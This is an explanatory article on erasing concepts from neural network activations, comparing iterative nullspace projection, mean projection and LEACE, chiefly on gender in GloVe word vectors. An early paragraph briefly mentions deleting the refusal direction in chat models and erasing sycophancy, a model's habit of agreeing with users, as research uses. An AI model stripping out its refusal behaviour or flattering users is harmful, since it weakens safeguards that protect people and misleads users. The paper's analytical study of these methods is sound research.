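# Removing concepts from neural network activations one direction at a time: what is left behind and what is damaged

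## What it means to erase a concept from activations

Concept erasure means editing the vectors inside a neural network until they no longer reveal a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the part of speech of a word. Most methods do this by deleting directions from the vectors. A deletion can leave part of the concept behind or remove unrelated information, and it often does both.

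The oldest motive for erasing a concept is fairness. An employer who screens applications by computer may want a classifier that cannot take gender or race into account. Leaving those fields off the form does not achieve this, because other features of the text correlate with them. Erasure is also a causal test of what a model uses. If the model needs a property, deleting it should make the model perform worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, by deleting grammatical properties and measuring how much worse its predictions became. More recently, researchers have applied erasure to the behaviour of chat models. Some delete the direction associated with refusal and see whether the model still declines harmful requests. Others try to erase sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user,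 as *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) did in 13 language models.

### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, representation or embedding. The activations that Avitan and colleagues studied contain between 768 and 5,376 numbers. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A single coordinate rarely means anything by itself, but a fixed weighted sum of coordinates may. The weights define a direction, written as a vector w of length 1. The dot product w·x (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, then add the results) is how far activation x extends along w.

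To test whether activations carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the activation alone. A linear probe computes w·x + b and chooses a class by whether the result is positive, so training one also yields a direction, w. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can learn curved boundaries between classes. Researchers compare the accuracy of either probe with that of always guessing the most common class.

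Part of a probe's accuracy may come from its capacity to memorise. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on randomly assigned labels. They called the gap in accuracy between the real task and the random one the probe's "selectivity". Even when a probe can extract a concept, the model may not use it. Elazar and colleagues could predict with 85.1% accuracy, from BERT's activations, whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for the majority guess. When they deleted this information from the last layer, BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

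### Deleting a direction

The basic operation is the orthogonal projection

x′ = x − (w·x)w.

The term (w·x)w is the part of x that lies along w, and subtracting it leaves the part at right angles to w. Since w·w = 1, the new score w·x′ is w·x − w·x = 0 for every input, so a probe that relied on w now gives every input the same answer.

In an example where activations have only two numbers, a probe has learned the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). A text about a woman has the activation (10, 5) and a text about a man has (3, 4). Their scores along w are 10 and 5, so a threshold of 7.5 separates them. Projecting out w subtracts (6, 8) from the first and (3, 4) from the second, which leaves (4, −3) and (0, 0). Both now score zero along w, but they are still five units apart. Their scores along (0.8, −0.6) are 5 and 0, so a new probe can separate them as easily as before. Removing that direction too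 would erase the difference, but it would also move both points to the origin and erase everything else the activations encoded.

Suppose instead that the first deletion had removed the direction from one point to the other, which is (7, 1) scaled to length 1. Both points would have landed on (−0.5, 3.5), and one dimension would remain for everything else. The choice of direction therefore matters at least as much as the number of directions. Real classes are clouds of points, and one projection cannot make two clouds identical. It can make their averages equal, which is exactly the condition under which linear probes fail.

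The methods in the following sections differ mainly in how they choose what to delete. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe, projects out its direction and repeats with a new probe. Directional ablation subtracts each activation's component along one fixed direction. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, computes in closed form the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared terms, that stops every linear probe from detecting the concept.

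All three delete a component rather than shrink it, which matters because a new probe can undo shrinking. If an edit reduces a component to a tenth of its size, the probe can multiply its weight by ten. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this on seven traits, including sycophancy, in three chat models. New linear probes had a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes, so chance is 0.5) of 0.893 both on the original activations and after a filter that shrinks directions without removing any. Deleting one direction with LEACE lowered it to 0.663, while deleting a random direction left it at 0.893. The LEACE result is still well above chance, probably because each eraser was fitted to only 120 examples in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, and a fit to so few examples may not carry over to new ones.

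### The first attempts, on word vectors

Researchers first tried concept erasure on word vectors, an older technology that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained word vectors on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, then projected out the difference between "he" and "she", and then the one between "man" and "woman". This moved "guy" from 1,826th to about sixth among the words closest to "she".

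Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made the subject known with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. The title is an analogy produced by 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. To find a gender direction, they took the differences within ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and used the direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. They used several pairs because any single pair has quirks ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). They then subtracted the component along this direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally far from both.

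The edit worked by Bolukbasi and colleagues' measures. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an "indirect" bias, in which neutral words cluster by gender among themselves ("receptionist" lies nearer to "softball" than to "football"). They had no ground truth to measure this bias against and offered only examples of improvement.

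Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remained in word vectors after a projection meant to remove it. They took the 500 words most biased towards men and the 500 most biased towards women in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others, where its accuracy was 88.9%, down from 98.3% before the edit. They attribute these results to the projection hardly changing the distances between most words. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver"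 and "teacher".

These words come from the extremes of the scale, so the percentages overstate how much one could recover about an average word. Still, the clustering result is hard to attribute to a powerful classifier. The border between two clusters of this kind is flat, so a linear probe could have separated the edited words about as well. The 2016 edit removed one direction completely, but other directions also encoded the concept.

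### Measuring what is left

Checking whether an edit has erased a concept requires training a new probe afterward. The score along the deleted direction is zero by construction, and even a classifier that took part in the erasure can miss information that remains. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this for a different technique, in which a network learns to classify the sentiment of tweets while also learning to defeat an adversary that guesses the author's race (inferred from dialect and location). The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, about chance on balanced data. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the final activations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the training.

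Residual information is whatever a newly trained probe can recover about the concept after erasure. Avitan and colleagues report it as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so the target is zero. The result depends on the kind of probe. For linear probes, the exact standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor achieves a lower loss on the concept than a constant guess, for any convex loss (the family that includes the usual training objectives). Nonlinear probes have no comparable standard. Even if one scores at chance, a different one might still recover the concept.

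Some concepts can be erased by removing a single direction. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the sound pattern that determines whether "a" or "an" is used. After a single direction was removed from the word embeddings of three models, a second linear probe could not beat chance, and a nonlinear probe stayed near chance. Whether removing one direction is enough therefore has to be tested for each concept.

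### Measuring what else was damaged

Collateral damage has no single measure, and the four in common use can disagree.

The crudest measure of damage is the number of dimensions removed. Projecting out one direction removes one dimension, and erasing a concept with many classes can remove many at a time. When Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on 41 kinds of grammatical dependency, each round removed 41 dimensions, so 18 rounds removed 738 of BERT's 768.

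The mean squared change is the squared distance between the old and new activation, averaged over inputs. It reflects how large the activations were along the deleted directions, but a small change doesn't show that the edit was good. In the two-dimensional example above, removing w moves the points by 10 and 5 units, a mean squared change of 62.5. Removing the direction of the line that joins them also gives 62.5, but only this second edit erases the concept.

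Accuracy on control tasks is closer to what users care about. A control task here means predicting a real property that the edit should preserve, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels. Avitan and colleagues use profession as the control for gender, and helpfulness as the control for the safety of a chatbot's answer. They train a probe for the control property before and after the edit and report the difference in accuracy. They acknowledge that this covers only the properties someone thought to list.

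The last measure is language-model loss. Researchers put the edited activations back into the network, let it finish its computation and record how much worse it predicts text, often in bits per byte (the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the true text using the model's predictions). This detects damage that nobody thought to test for, but it also picks up the effect of losing the concept itself. A rise in loss is therefore ambiguous, because in the causal test described earlier, the same rise counts as proof that the model was using the concept.

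Researchers use controls to try to separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of other damage. Elazar and colleagues compared each deletion with the deletion of an equal number of random directions. For the grammatical dependencies, INLP cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12.3%, so the drop by itself is weak evidence that BERT uses the dependencies. They also gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the edit had destroyed something besides the dependencies. Matching the number of directions is a lenient control, because a few directions often carry most of the variance in activations and a random one will usually miss them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a stricter control and removes a random subspace large enough to carry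 the same share of the variance as the real deletion.

### Three ways of repeating a removal

One deletion is seldom enough, and it can be repeated in three ways. INLP repeats it for one concept at one layer, because each new probe may find a direction that the previous ones missed. For a concept with two classes, n rounds remove at most n dimensions. Residual information should fall with every round while damage accumulates, so in practice it matters whether the information becomes acceptably low before the damage becomes too great.

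One can also remove the same concept at successive layers, because a network may use clues elsewhere in the text to rebuild at layer 10 what an edit deleted at layer 9. Directional ablation deletes one fixed direction throughout the network. Belrose and colleagues instead fit a new eraser at each layer, from first to last. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited network may fail to remove the concept.

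Finally, one can remove different concepts in turn, such as gender and then race. The second eraser works on activations that the first has already altered. Where two concepts overlap, removing one also removes part of the other.

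## Gender in word vectors, removed in thirty-five rounds

Gonen and Goldberg showed that word vectors keep most of their gender information after one hand-picked direction is deleted. A year later, Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on the same problem. They learned the directions from labelled words and ran the procedure for 35 rounds.

### What happens in a round

The first round of INLP trains a linear classifier on labelled vectors. With two classes, this gives a single weight vector, w₁, which can be scaled to length 1. Its nullspace is the set of all vectors that score zero on it, in other words everything at right angles to w₁. INLP moves each vector to the nearest point in that nullspace, using the orthogonal projection

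P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the operation x − (w·x)w from the previous section, written as a matrix.

The second round trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and projects out its direction, w₂, too. The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. The result is a single matrix P, which can also be applied to words that had no label.

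The orthogonal projection moves each vector the least of all projections onto the nullspace of w₁, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues call it the least harmful. This guarantee applies only once w₁ is fixed, so it does not show that w₁ is the best direction to delete.

Each round on a two-class concept removes at most one dimension, so vectors that originally spanned r dimensions span at least r − n after n rounds.

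### Why successive directions are at right angles

The second classifier does not reuse w₁ because of how linear classifiers are trained, not because the algorithm has a rule against it. At each step, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adds a multiple of one example's vector to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the final weight vector is therefore a sum of multiples of the training vectors. In the second round, all of those vectors are at right angles to w₁, so w₂ is too, and w₁·w₂ = 0.

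In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, projecting out (0.6, 0.8) left the points (4, −3) and (0, 0). Any weighted sum of these points is a multiple of (4, −3), so the second classifier can only find the direction (0.8, −0.6).

Ravfogel and colleagues prove this in a lemma that assumes a convex loss, training by stochastic gradient descent and initial weights of zero. The projected data have no component along w₁, so if the initial weights had one, no gradient update would ever remove it. Adam, a popular alternative to stochastic gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the update separately, so the finished weights need not be a sum of training vectors. Convexity rules out false minima where training could get stuck, but the argument about sums would hold without it.

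*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without describing the training. Its proof uses the representer theorem, under which the best weight vector for a broad family of problems can be written as a weighted sum of the training vectors.

Orthogonality is what makes the product of the projections a projection itself. For two rounds, the product is

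P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₁·w₂)w₂w₁ᵀ.

When w₁·w₂ = 0, the last term disappears and the matrix subtracts both components. The order of the two rounds no longer matters, and applying the matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once, which is the definition of a projection. Its output is at right angles to both w₁ and w₂. The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds.

If the directions are not orthogonal, a later deletion can partly undo an earlier one. Take w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector (5, 10). Projecting out w₁ gives (0, 10). Projecting out w₂ then subtracts (4.8, 6.4) and gives (−4.8, 3.6), which again has a component along w₁. Each further pass through the two projections shrinks the vector to 36% of its previous length. *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* (2023) recounts that von Neumann proved that repeating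 two projections indefinitely converges to the projection onto the intersection of their subspaces. Halperin extended the result to any finite number of subspaces, but INLP makes only one pass through its projections.

### Numerical error and its remedy

In practice, the directions are never exactly at right angles, because the computer rounds its arithmetic and training stops before it reaches the exact minimum. The leftover term (w₁·w₂)w₂w₁ᵀ is then small but not zero. Multiplying dozens of projection matrices accumulates many such terms, which can reintroduce traces of the deleted directions.

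Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the multiplication. For each classifier they store the matrix Rᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ, which keeps only the component along wᵢ, and they rely on a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel:

N(w₁) ∩ … ∩ N(wₙ) = N(R₁ + … + Rₙ).

Here N stands for the nullspace. The left side of the formula contains the vectors that score zero on every classifier, and these are exactly the vectors that the sum of the stored matrices sends to zero. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) includes the case of two subspaces as a lemma. The general formula follows from a dot product. If the sum sends x to zero, then the dot product of x with the result is also zero. That dot product equals (w₁·x)² + … + (wₙ·x)². None of the squares can be negative, so every score must be zero.

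After each round, INLP adds the new matrix to the running sum, recomputes the sum's nullspace and projects the original vectors onto it, so errors do not build up from one projection to the next. The result is a valid projection even if the assumptions of the orthogonality lemma fail. For example, if w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and the formula correctly maps every vector to zero.

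*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this safeguard. The experiment reproduced a variant of the procedure that trains each probe with Adam and multiplies the projections literally. The artificial data had four dimensions and each round deleted two directions, so two rounds should have deleted everything. In one condition, the probes kept succeeding for an average of 5.75 rounds, in runs capped at eight, and the accumulated matrix still preserved about two dimensions.

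### The experiment on GloVe

GloVe is a widely used set of word vectors, built from counts of how often words appear near each other. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 300-dimensional version and kept the 150,000 most common words. They scored each word along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then labelled the 7,500 words at the male end as male-biased, the 7,500 at the female end as female-biased, and another 7,500 with scores close to zero as neutral. They set aside 30% of the words for testing.

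The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. It had to distinguish all three classes, and such a classifier typically has one weight vector per class. Each round could therefore remove up to three dimensions, and 35 rounds could remove up to 105 of the 300.

Before the edit, a linear classifier could tell the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy, as expected, since the labels came from a linear score. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing between two classes of equal size.

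More surprisingly, the labelling direction mattered little. In their blog post *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar report that accuracy was still 98.7% after they removed the he–she, John–Mary and father–mother directions. Removing only the first learned direction lowered it to 86%. In the paper, Ravfogel and colleagues similarly compare ten rounds of INLP with ten hand-picked pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

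| Deleted from the GloVe vectors | Accuracy of a new linear classifier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Three hand-picked directions | 98.7% |
| Ten hand-picked directions | 80.7% |
| First learned direction | 86% |
| Ten rounds of INLP | 54.4% |
| Thirty-five rounds of INLP | 49.3% |

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that gender is encoded in many subtle ways that people would not think of. The comparison supports learning the directions from data, but it somewhat favors INLP. INLP chose its directions to predict the same labels that the test uses, and if its ten rounds used the three-class classifier, they may have deleted as many as 30 dimensions, compared with ten for the other method.

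Thirty-five rounds were also more than INLP needed to pass the linear test. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart had fallen to 50.5% after 14 rounds.

### The gender information that remained

A nonlinear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, still recovered gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected something like this, because INLP removes only what linear classifiers can use. Another nonlinear classifier, an SVM that compares words by their distance from one another, did no better than chance, so that test alone would have suggested that the gender information was gone. Gonen and Goldberg had used a classifier of that kind to show the flaws in the earlier method.

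The edited vectors also did well on the clustering test. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted the 2,000 most male-biased and 2,000 most female-biased words into two clusters without using the labels. The score, which is 100% when the clusters match the genders perfectly, fell from 100% to 0.31%. This is a large improvement over the single-direction edit that Gonen and Goldberg examined, which left the two groups almost intact.

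They then applied the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether one group of words lies closer to men's names and another to women's. They found no significant association between gender and career or family (p = 0.855), mathematics or art (p = 0.302), or science or art (p = 0.761). The word lists are short, so a moderate association could easily go undetected.

INLP did much less to reduce bias among neighbouring words. For each profession on a list from Bolukbasi and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of the 100 nearest words had originally leaned towards one gender. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original lean fell only from 0.852 before the edit to 0.734 after 35 rounds.

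The geometry of projection explains much of this. When INLP projects out w, the squared distance between two words x and y becomes

|x − y|² − (w·x − w·y)².

Removing w does not change the distance between two words with equal scores along w. Words that lean in opposite directions move closer together, but many of the words near each one may still share its lean.

Ravfogel and colleagues use an upper bound based on the same calculation to argue that INLP does little damage. The bound limits how much any one round can change the distance between two words, but the total change it allows grows with every round. It also treats the whole component along w as gender, though that direction may encode other things.

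They also point out a weakness in the neighbour measure. "Chemist" may still count as male-biased only because it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male, and being close to scientific words is part of what "chemist" means. This is a fair objection to reading 0.734 as a measure of prejudice, but it is still useful as a measure of residual information, because anyone who knows how the neighbours used to lean can make a good guess about the word itself. On the code page *nullspace projection*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ask users not to treat the edited vectors as gender-neutral.

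### Does gender take up dozens of directions?

The main argument for repeating the deletion is that no single direction contains all the gender information. Ravfogel and colleagues write that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions", which may be harder to interpret than the he–she direction. Ravfogel and Elazar add that many planes at right angles to each other can roughly separate the words by gender. On this view, each round removes more of the gender information, and the number of rounds shows how widely it is spread.

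Jin and colleagues show that the number of rounds cannot be interpreted this way. In their simplest example, S and N are independent random numbers, and the label depends only on whether S is positive. If the vector is (S, N), the first classifier uses only S. Deleting S leaves N, which contains no information about the label, so INLP stops after one round.

Now suppose the vector is (S + N, N). It contains the same information, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S. The best linear classifier does this subtraction, so its direction is (1, −1) scaled to length 1. Projecting out that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. The sign of this component still matches the label about 65% of the time, so a second round has to delete it, which leaves nothing of either number. Deleting the first coordinate at the start would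 have removed the label and kept N. INLP needed two rounds because the direction that best predicts the label was not the best one to delete.

The gap can be much wider, as another example shows, in which the target depended on two of eight dimensions. In the original coordinates, a version of INLP that deletes one direction per round needed two rounds. Jin and colleagues then stretched the space by up to three times as much in some directions as in others, which loses no information. In all 50 stretched versions they tried, the procedure deleted all eight dimensions.

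They also tested activations from V-JEPA2, a video model, where the concept was whether a hand is touching an object. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a touching example higher than a non-touching one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before erasure, that chance was 0.822 in every version of the coordinates. After ten rounds, it averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in versions with a tenfold stretch.

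This is consistent with the accuracy figures for GloVe. People use the GloVe vectors in their published coordinates, and in those coordinates the linear classifier could no longer predict gender after 35 rounds of INLP. But the number of rounds depends on the coordinates and on the method for choosing each direction, so it is weak evidence that gender occupies dozens of dimensions. A better choice of direction might have made most of the rounds unnecessary.

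### What else changed in the vectors

To check whether the edit had damaged anything else, Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after it. Most of the lists still made sense. "Lawyers" kept all three of its neighbours, and "ordered" replaced "purchase" in the list for "order".

First names changed much more. Before the edit, the nearest words to "robert" were "richard", "william" and "james". Afterwards, the nearest was "pattinson", the actor's surname. "Sophia" moved from "anna", "lydia" and "julia" to "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi". Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as a shift towards surnames and place names, which have no gender. But if the edit had removed only gender, one would expect "robert" to end up among first names of both genders. Its move towards surnames suggests that the edit also removed part of what marks a word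 as a first name. The two properties are hard to separate here because first names are among the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary.

The word vectors scored higher on four tests of word similarity after the edit. One of these, SimLex-999, is a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Good word vectors should place similar words close together, and the correlation between the vectors and the human ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Scores on the other three tests rose by between 0.044 and 0.104.

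Ravfogel and colleagues called the improvement surprising, because a projection can only discard information. They suggested, without testing the idea, that many words have a large gender component that does not affect how people judge similarity, so removing it brings the vectors closer to human judgement.

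## The same task done with one projection

INLP took a dozen or more rounds to hide gender from a linear classifier because it deleted the directions that classifiers use. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead deleted the direction between the averages of the two classes, and found in experiments that one deletion was enough. The next year, Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that linear probes fail exactly when all the class averages are equal.

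### Projecting out the class-mean gap

Mean projection computes the average vector of each class, for example μ₁ for the female-biased words and μ₀ for the male-biased ones. It scales the difference between them, the class-mean gap δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to length 1 and projects it out of every vector, using the same formula as a round of INLP. It trains no classifier. Unequal class sizes affect it less than they affect INLP, because each class contributes one average however many examples it has.

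Projecting every point in a class projects the class mean in the same way. The means μ₁ and μ₀ differ only along δ, so projecting out δ maps them to the same point.

With n classes, the averages can differ in up to n − 1 independent directions, and the projection has to delete all of them. For the male-biased, female-biased and neutral words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted two directions, one from the neutral average to the male-biased average and one from the neutral average to the female-biased average. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a version with one direction per class, which is the class average minus the average of everything else. That gives n directions, but a weighted sum of them is zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions.

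### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

The proof in *LEACE* relies on Jensen's inequality. If a function is convex (curved upwards, like a bowl), its average over a set of points is at least its value at the average point.

Suppose a linear predictor gives each activation x the score w·x + b, and L is a convex loss that compares this score with the true class z. Applying Jensen's inequality within each class gives

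E[L(w·x + b, z)] ≥ E[L(w·μ_z + b, z)],

where E means the average over the data and μ_z is the average activation of class z. If every class has the same average μ, the right side becomes E[L(w·μ + b, z)]. The score w·μ + b is the same number for every input, so this is the loss of a constant guess. No linear predictor can therefore do better than the best constant guess, which is the definition of linear guardedness.

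The converse also holds. Suppose class 1 makes up a share p of a two-class dataset. The best constant guess then gives class 1 a probability of p. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is −p(1 − p)δ. Unless δ is zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor can beat the constant guess.

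The same condition can be written in terms of covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. If the labels are 0 and 1, the covariance between coordinate i of the activation and the label is p(1 − p)δᵢ. This is zero for every coordinate exactly when the class-mean gap is zero. With more classes, the rule applies to a separate 0/1 label for each class. This form is convenient because covariances can be computed one batch at a time, and the LEACE formula starts from them.

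The theorem also covers some earlier methods whose inventors had not proved that the methods worked. One is spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the directions in which activations and labels vary together. With two classes there is only one such direction, δ, so SAL and mean projection are the same operation. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) lists both among the methods that guarantee linear guardedness.

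### How fast repeated projections close the gap

The theorem makes it possible to calculate why INLP needs so many rounds. Suppose a round deletes a direction w of length 1 that makes an angle θ with the gap. The gap becomes δ − (w·δ)w, and by Pythagoras its squared length is

|δ|² − (w·δ)² = |δ|²(1 − cos²θ) = |δ|² sin²θ.

One round therefore multiplies the gap by sin θ. After k rounds its length is

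|δ| × sin θ₁ × sin θ₂ × … × sin θₖ,

where each angle is measured from the gap that remained before that round. This is elementary algebra and assumes nothing about how the data are distributed.

| Angle in every round | Gap left by one round | Rounds until less than a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 1 |
| 30° | 50% | 4 |
| 45° | 71% | 7 |
| 60° | 87% | 17 |
| 80° | 98% | 151 |

Mean projection is the 0° case, and the two-dimensional example in the first section was a 45° case. The gap between the two texts was (7, 1), about 7.1 units long, and projecting out the probe's direction (0.6, 0.8) left them 5 units apart.

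Each round closes some of the gap if its linear classifier beats a constant guess. EleutherAI, a research group that contributed to *LEACE*, proved in a blog post on the class-mean gap that the weights of such a classifier make an angle of less than 90° with δ. The proof covers convex losses that never rise as the score moves towards the correct class, including those in common use. But the angle can be arbitrarily close to 90°, so a round may close almost none of the gap.

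The support vector machine that INLP used on GloVe can point away from the gap because its direction depends mainly on the points near the border between the classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that the points deep inside each class can be arranged in many ways without changing that direction, although their arrangement affects how well the classes can be separated after the projection.

A classifier may also use a second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. In Jin and colleagues' example with the vector (S + N, N), the best classifier points along (1, −1) because subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes N. N has the same average in both classes, so the difference between the class means lies along the first coordinate, 45° from the classifier's direction. Mean projection deletes the first coordinate, so it needs only one round and keeps N in the second. It still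 needs only one round if the space is stretched, because the difference between two class means is still a single direction.

The formula gives the size of the remaining gap, not a probe's accuracy. A tenth of the original gap may be undetectable if the activations vary widely in that direction, or easy to detect if they vary little.

### The rerun on GloVe

Haghighatkhah and colleagues reproduced Ravfogel and colleagues' GloVe results, then ran mean projection on the same words and labels.

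| | Mean projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, three classes | 34.2% | 34.9% after 12 rounds |
| Linear accuracy, two classes | 50.6% | 50.5% after 14 rounds |
| Nonlinear accuracy, two classes | 81.6% | 85.0% after 35 rounds |
| Changed neighbours of random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours of first names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |

The two papers report different accuracies for what looks like the same test because they count classes differently. Ravfogel and colleagues reported 49.3% for two classes, where guessing gives 50%. The 34% in the later paper includes neutral words as a third class, so guessing gives 33.3%. Both methods are therefore close to chance on both tests. The single projection deletes one dimension for two classes or two dimensions for three, while 12 rounds of three-class INLP delete up to 36.

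Mean projection's apparent 3.4-point advantage on the nonlinear probe probably reflects how well the probe happened to train on each set of vectors, rather than how much information about gender each method left. By the time INLP has brought linear probes down to chance, the directions it has deleted should include almost all of the class-mean gap. Its output could then be closely approximated by deleting more directions from the output of mean projection, which cannot add information about gender.

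The neighbour lists differ more, and the difference is easier to interpret. For example, "robert" kept all three of its original neighbours after mean projection, whereas INLP replaced them all. INLP's extra rounds therefore caused that loss, which was not necessary to hide gender from a linear classifier. Of the 24 new neighbours that first names gained under mean projection, 14 were other first names, including five of the opposite gender. Some names still moved a long way. "Sophia" gained "hagia" and "antipolis", as it had under INLP, and the nearest words to "ariel" became "israel", "israeli" and "gaza".

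The two methods were about equally weak at reducing stereotyped neighbours. Mean projection lowered the correlation between a profession's original lean and its neighbours' lean to 0.745, and INLP lowered it to 0.734.

### The test with random projections

INLP still appeared to have one advantage, because it raised the word-similarity score on SimLex-999 much more than mean projection did. If Ravfogel and colleagues were right that removing gender caused the improvement, INLP's later rounds might have been removing subtle gender information that a single projection misses.

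Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the improvement came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when the linear classifier was already close to chance. They then replaced some or all of the INLP rounds with projections along random directions and repeated each version 500 times.

| Deleted from the GloVe vectors | Average SimLex-999 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.373 |
| Mean projection | 0.385 |
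| 35 random directions | 0.447 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Mean projection followed by random deletions produced about 90% of INLP's gain, and the 95% interval for this combination, 0.46 to 0.50, includes the full INLP score. So the later rounds of INLP had much the same effect as deleting random dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from reducing the number of dimensions in general.

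That is mostly right, but gender seems to play some part. Random deletions alone gained 0.074 and mean projection alone gained 0.012, while the two together gained 0.105, more than the sum of the separate gains. The random draw also favoured directions in which the words vary most, so the result may not hold for deleting any 34 dimensions.

They ran the same comparison on the Word Embedding Association Test, where zero means no association between gender and the chosen topics. For career and family, the score was 0.738 in the original vectors, 0.173 after mean projection and 0.008 after 35 rounds of INLP. For science and art, the scores were 0.467, 0.110 and −0.310, so INLP reversed the association. The p-value that Ravfogel and colleagues reported for this test did not show the reversal.

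Deleting random directions after mean projection lowered the average score for career and family to about INLP's level. Deleting random directions from the original vectors mostly raised the scores slightly, so the main gender direction had to be removed first for random deletions to lower them. The further drop in INLP's scores after that removal is no evidence that INLP was finding more gender information.

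### Equal averages with unequal classes

Linear guardedness limits how far a linear classifier can reduce its loss, but the classifier can still be more accurate than chance. Suppose the projected activations have a single coordinate, with class A at −1, −1 and 2, and class B at 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so they are linearly guarded. Yet a threshold at 0 that assigns negative numbers to A and positive numbers to B classifies two thirds of the points correctly.

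The threshold does not reduce the loss because its mistakes are large. For example, the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the size of the score, counted as positive if the score is on the correct side and negative otherwise. If the coordinate itself is the score for class B, two points in each class have m = 1 and a loss of 0, while the third has m = −2 and a loss of 3. The average loss is 1, the same as for a predictor that always outputs zero.

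In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) showed that for any convex loss and any error rate above zero, there are one-dimensional data on which some threshold achieves that error rate, but the predictor with the lowest loss is wrong almost every time. In these data, most of each class lies just on its own side of zero, and a few points lie far out on the wrong side. Classes A and B have this shape, with the distances chosen so that their averages are equal.

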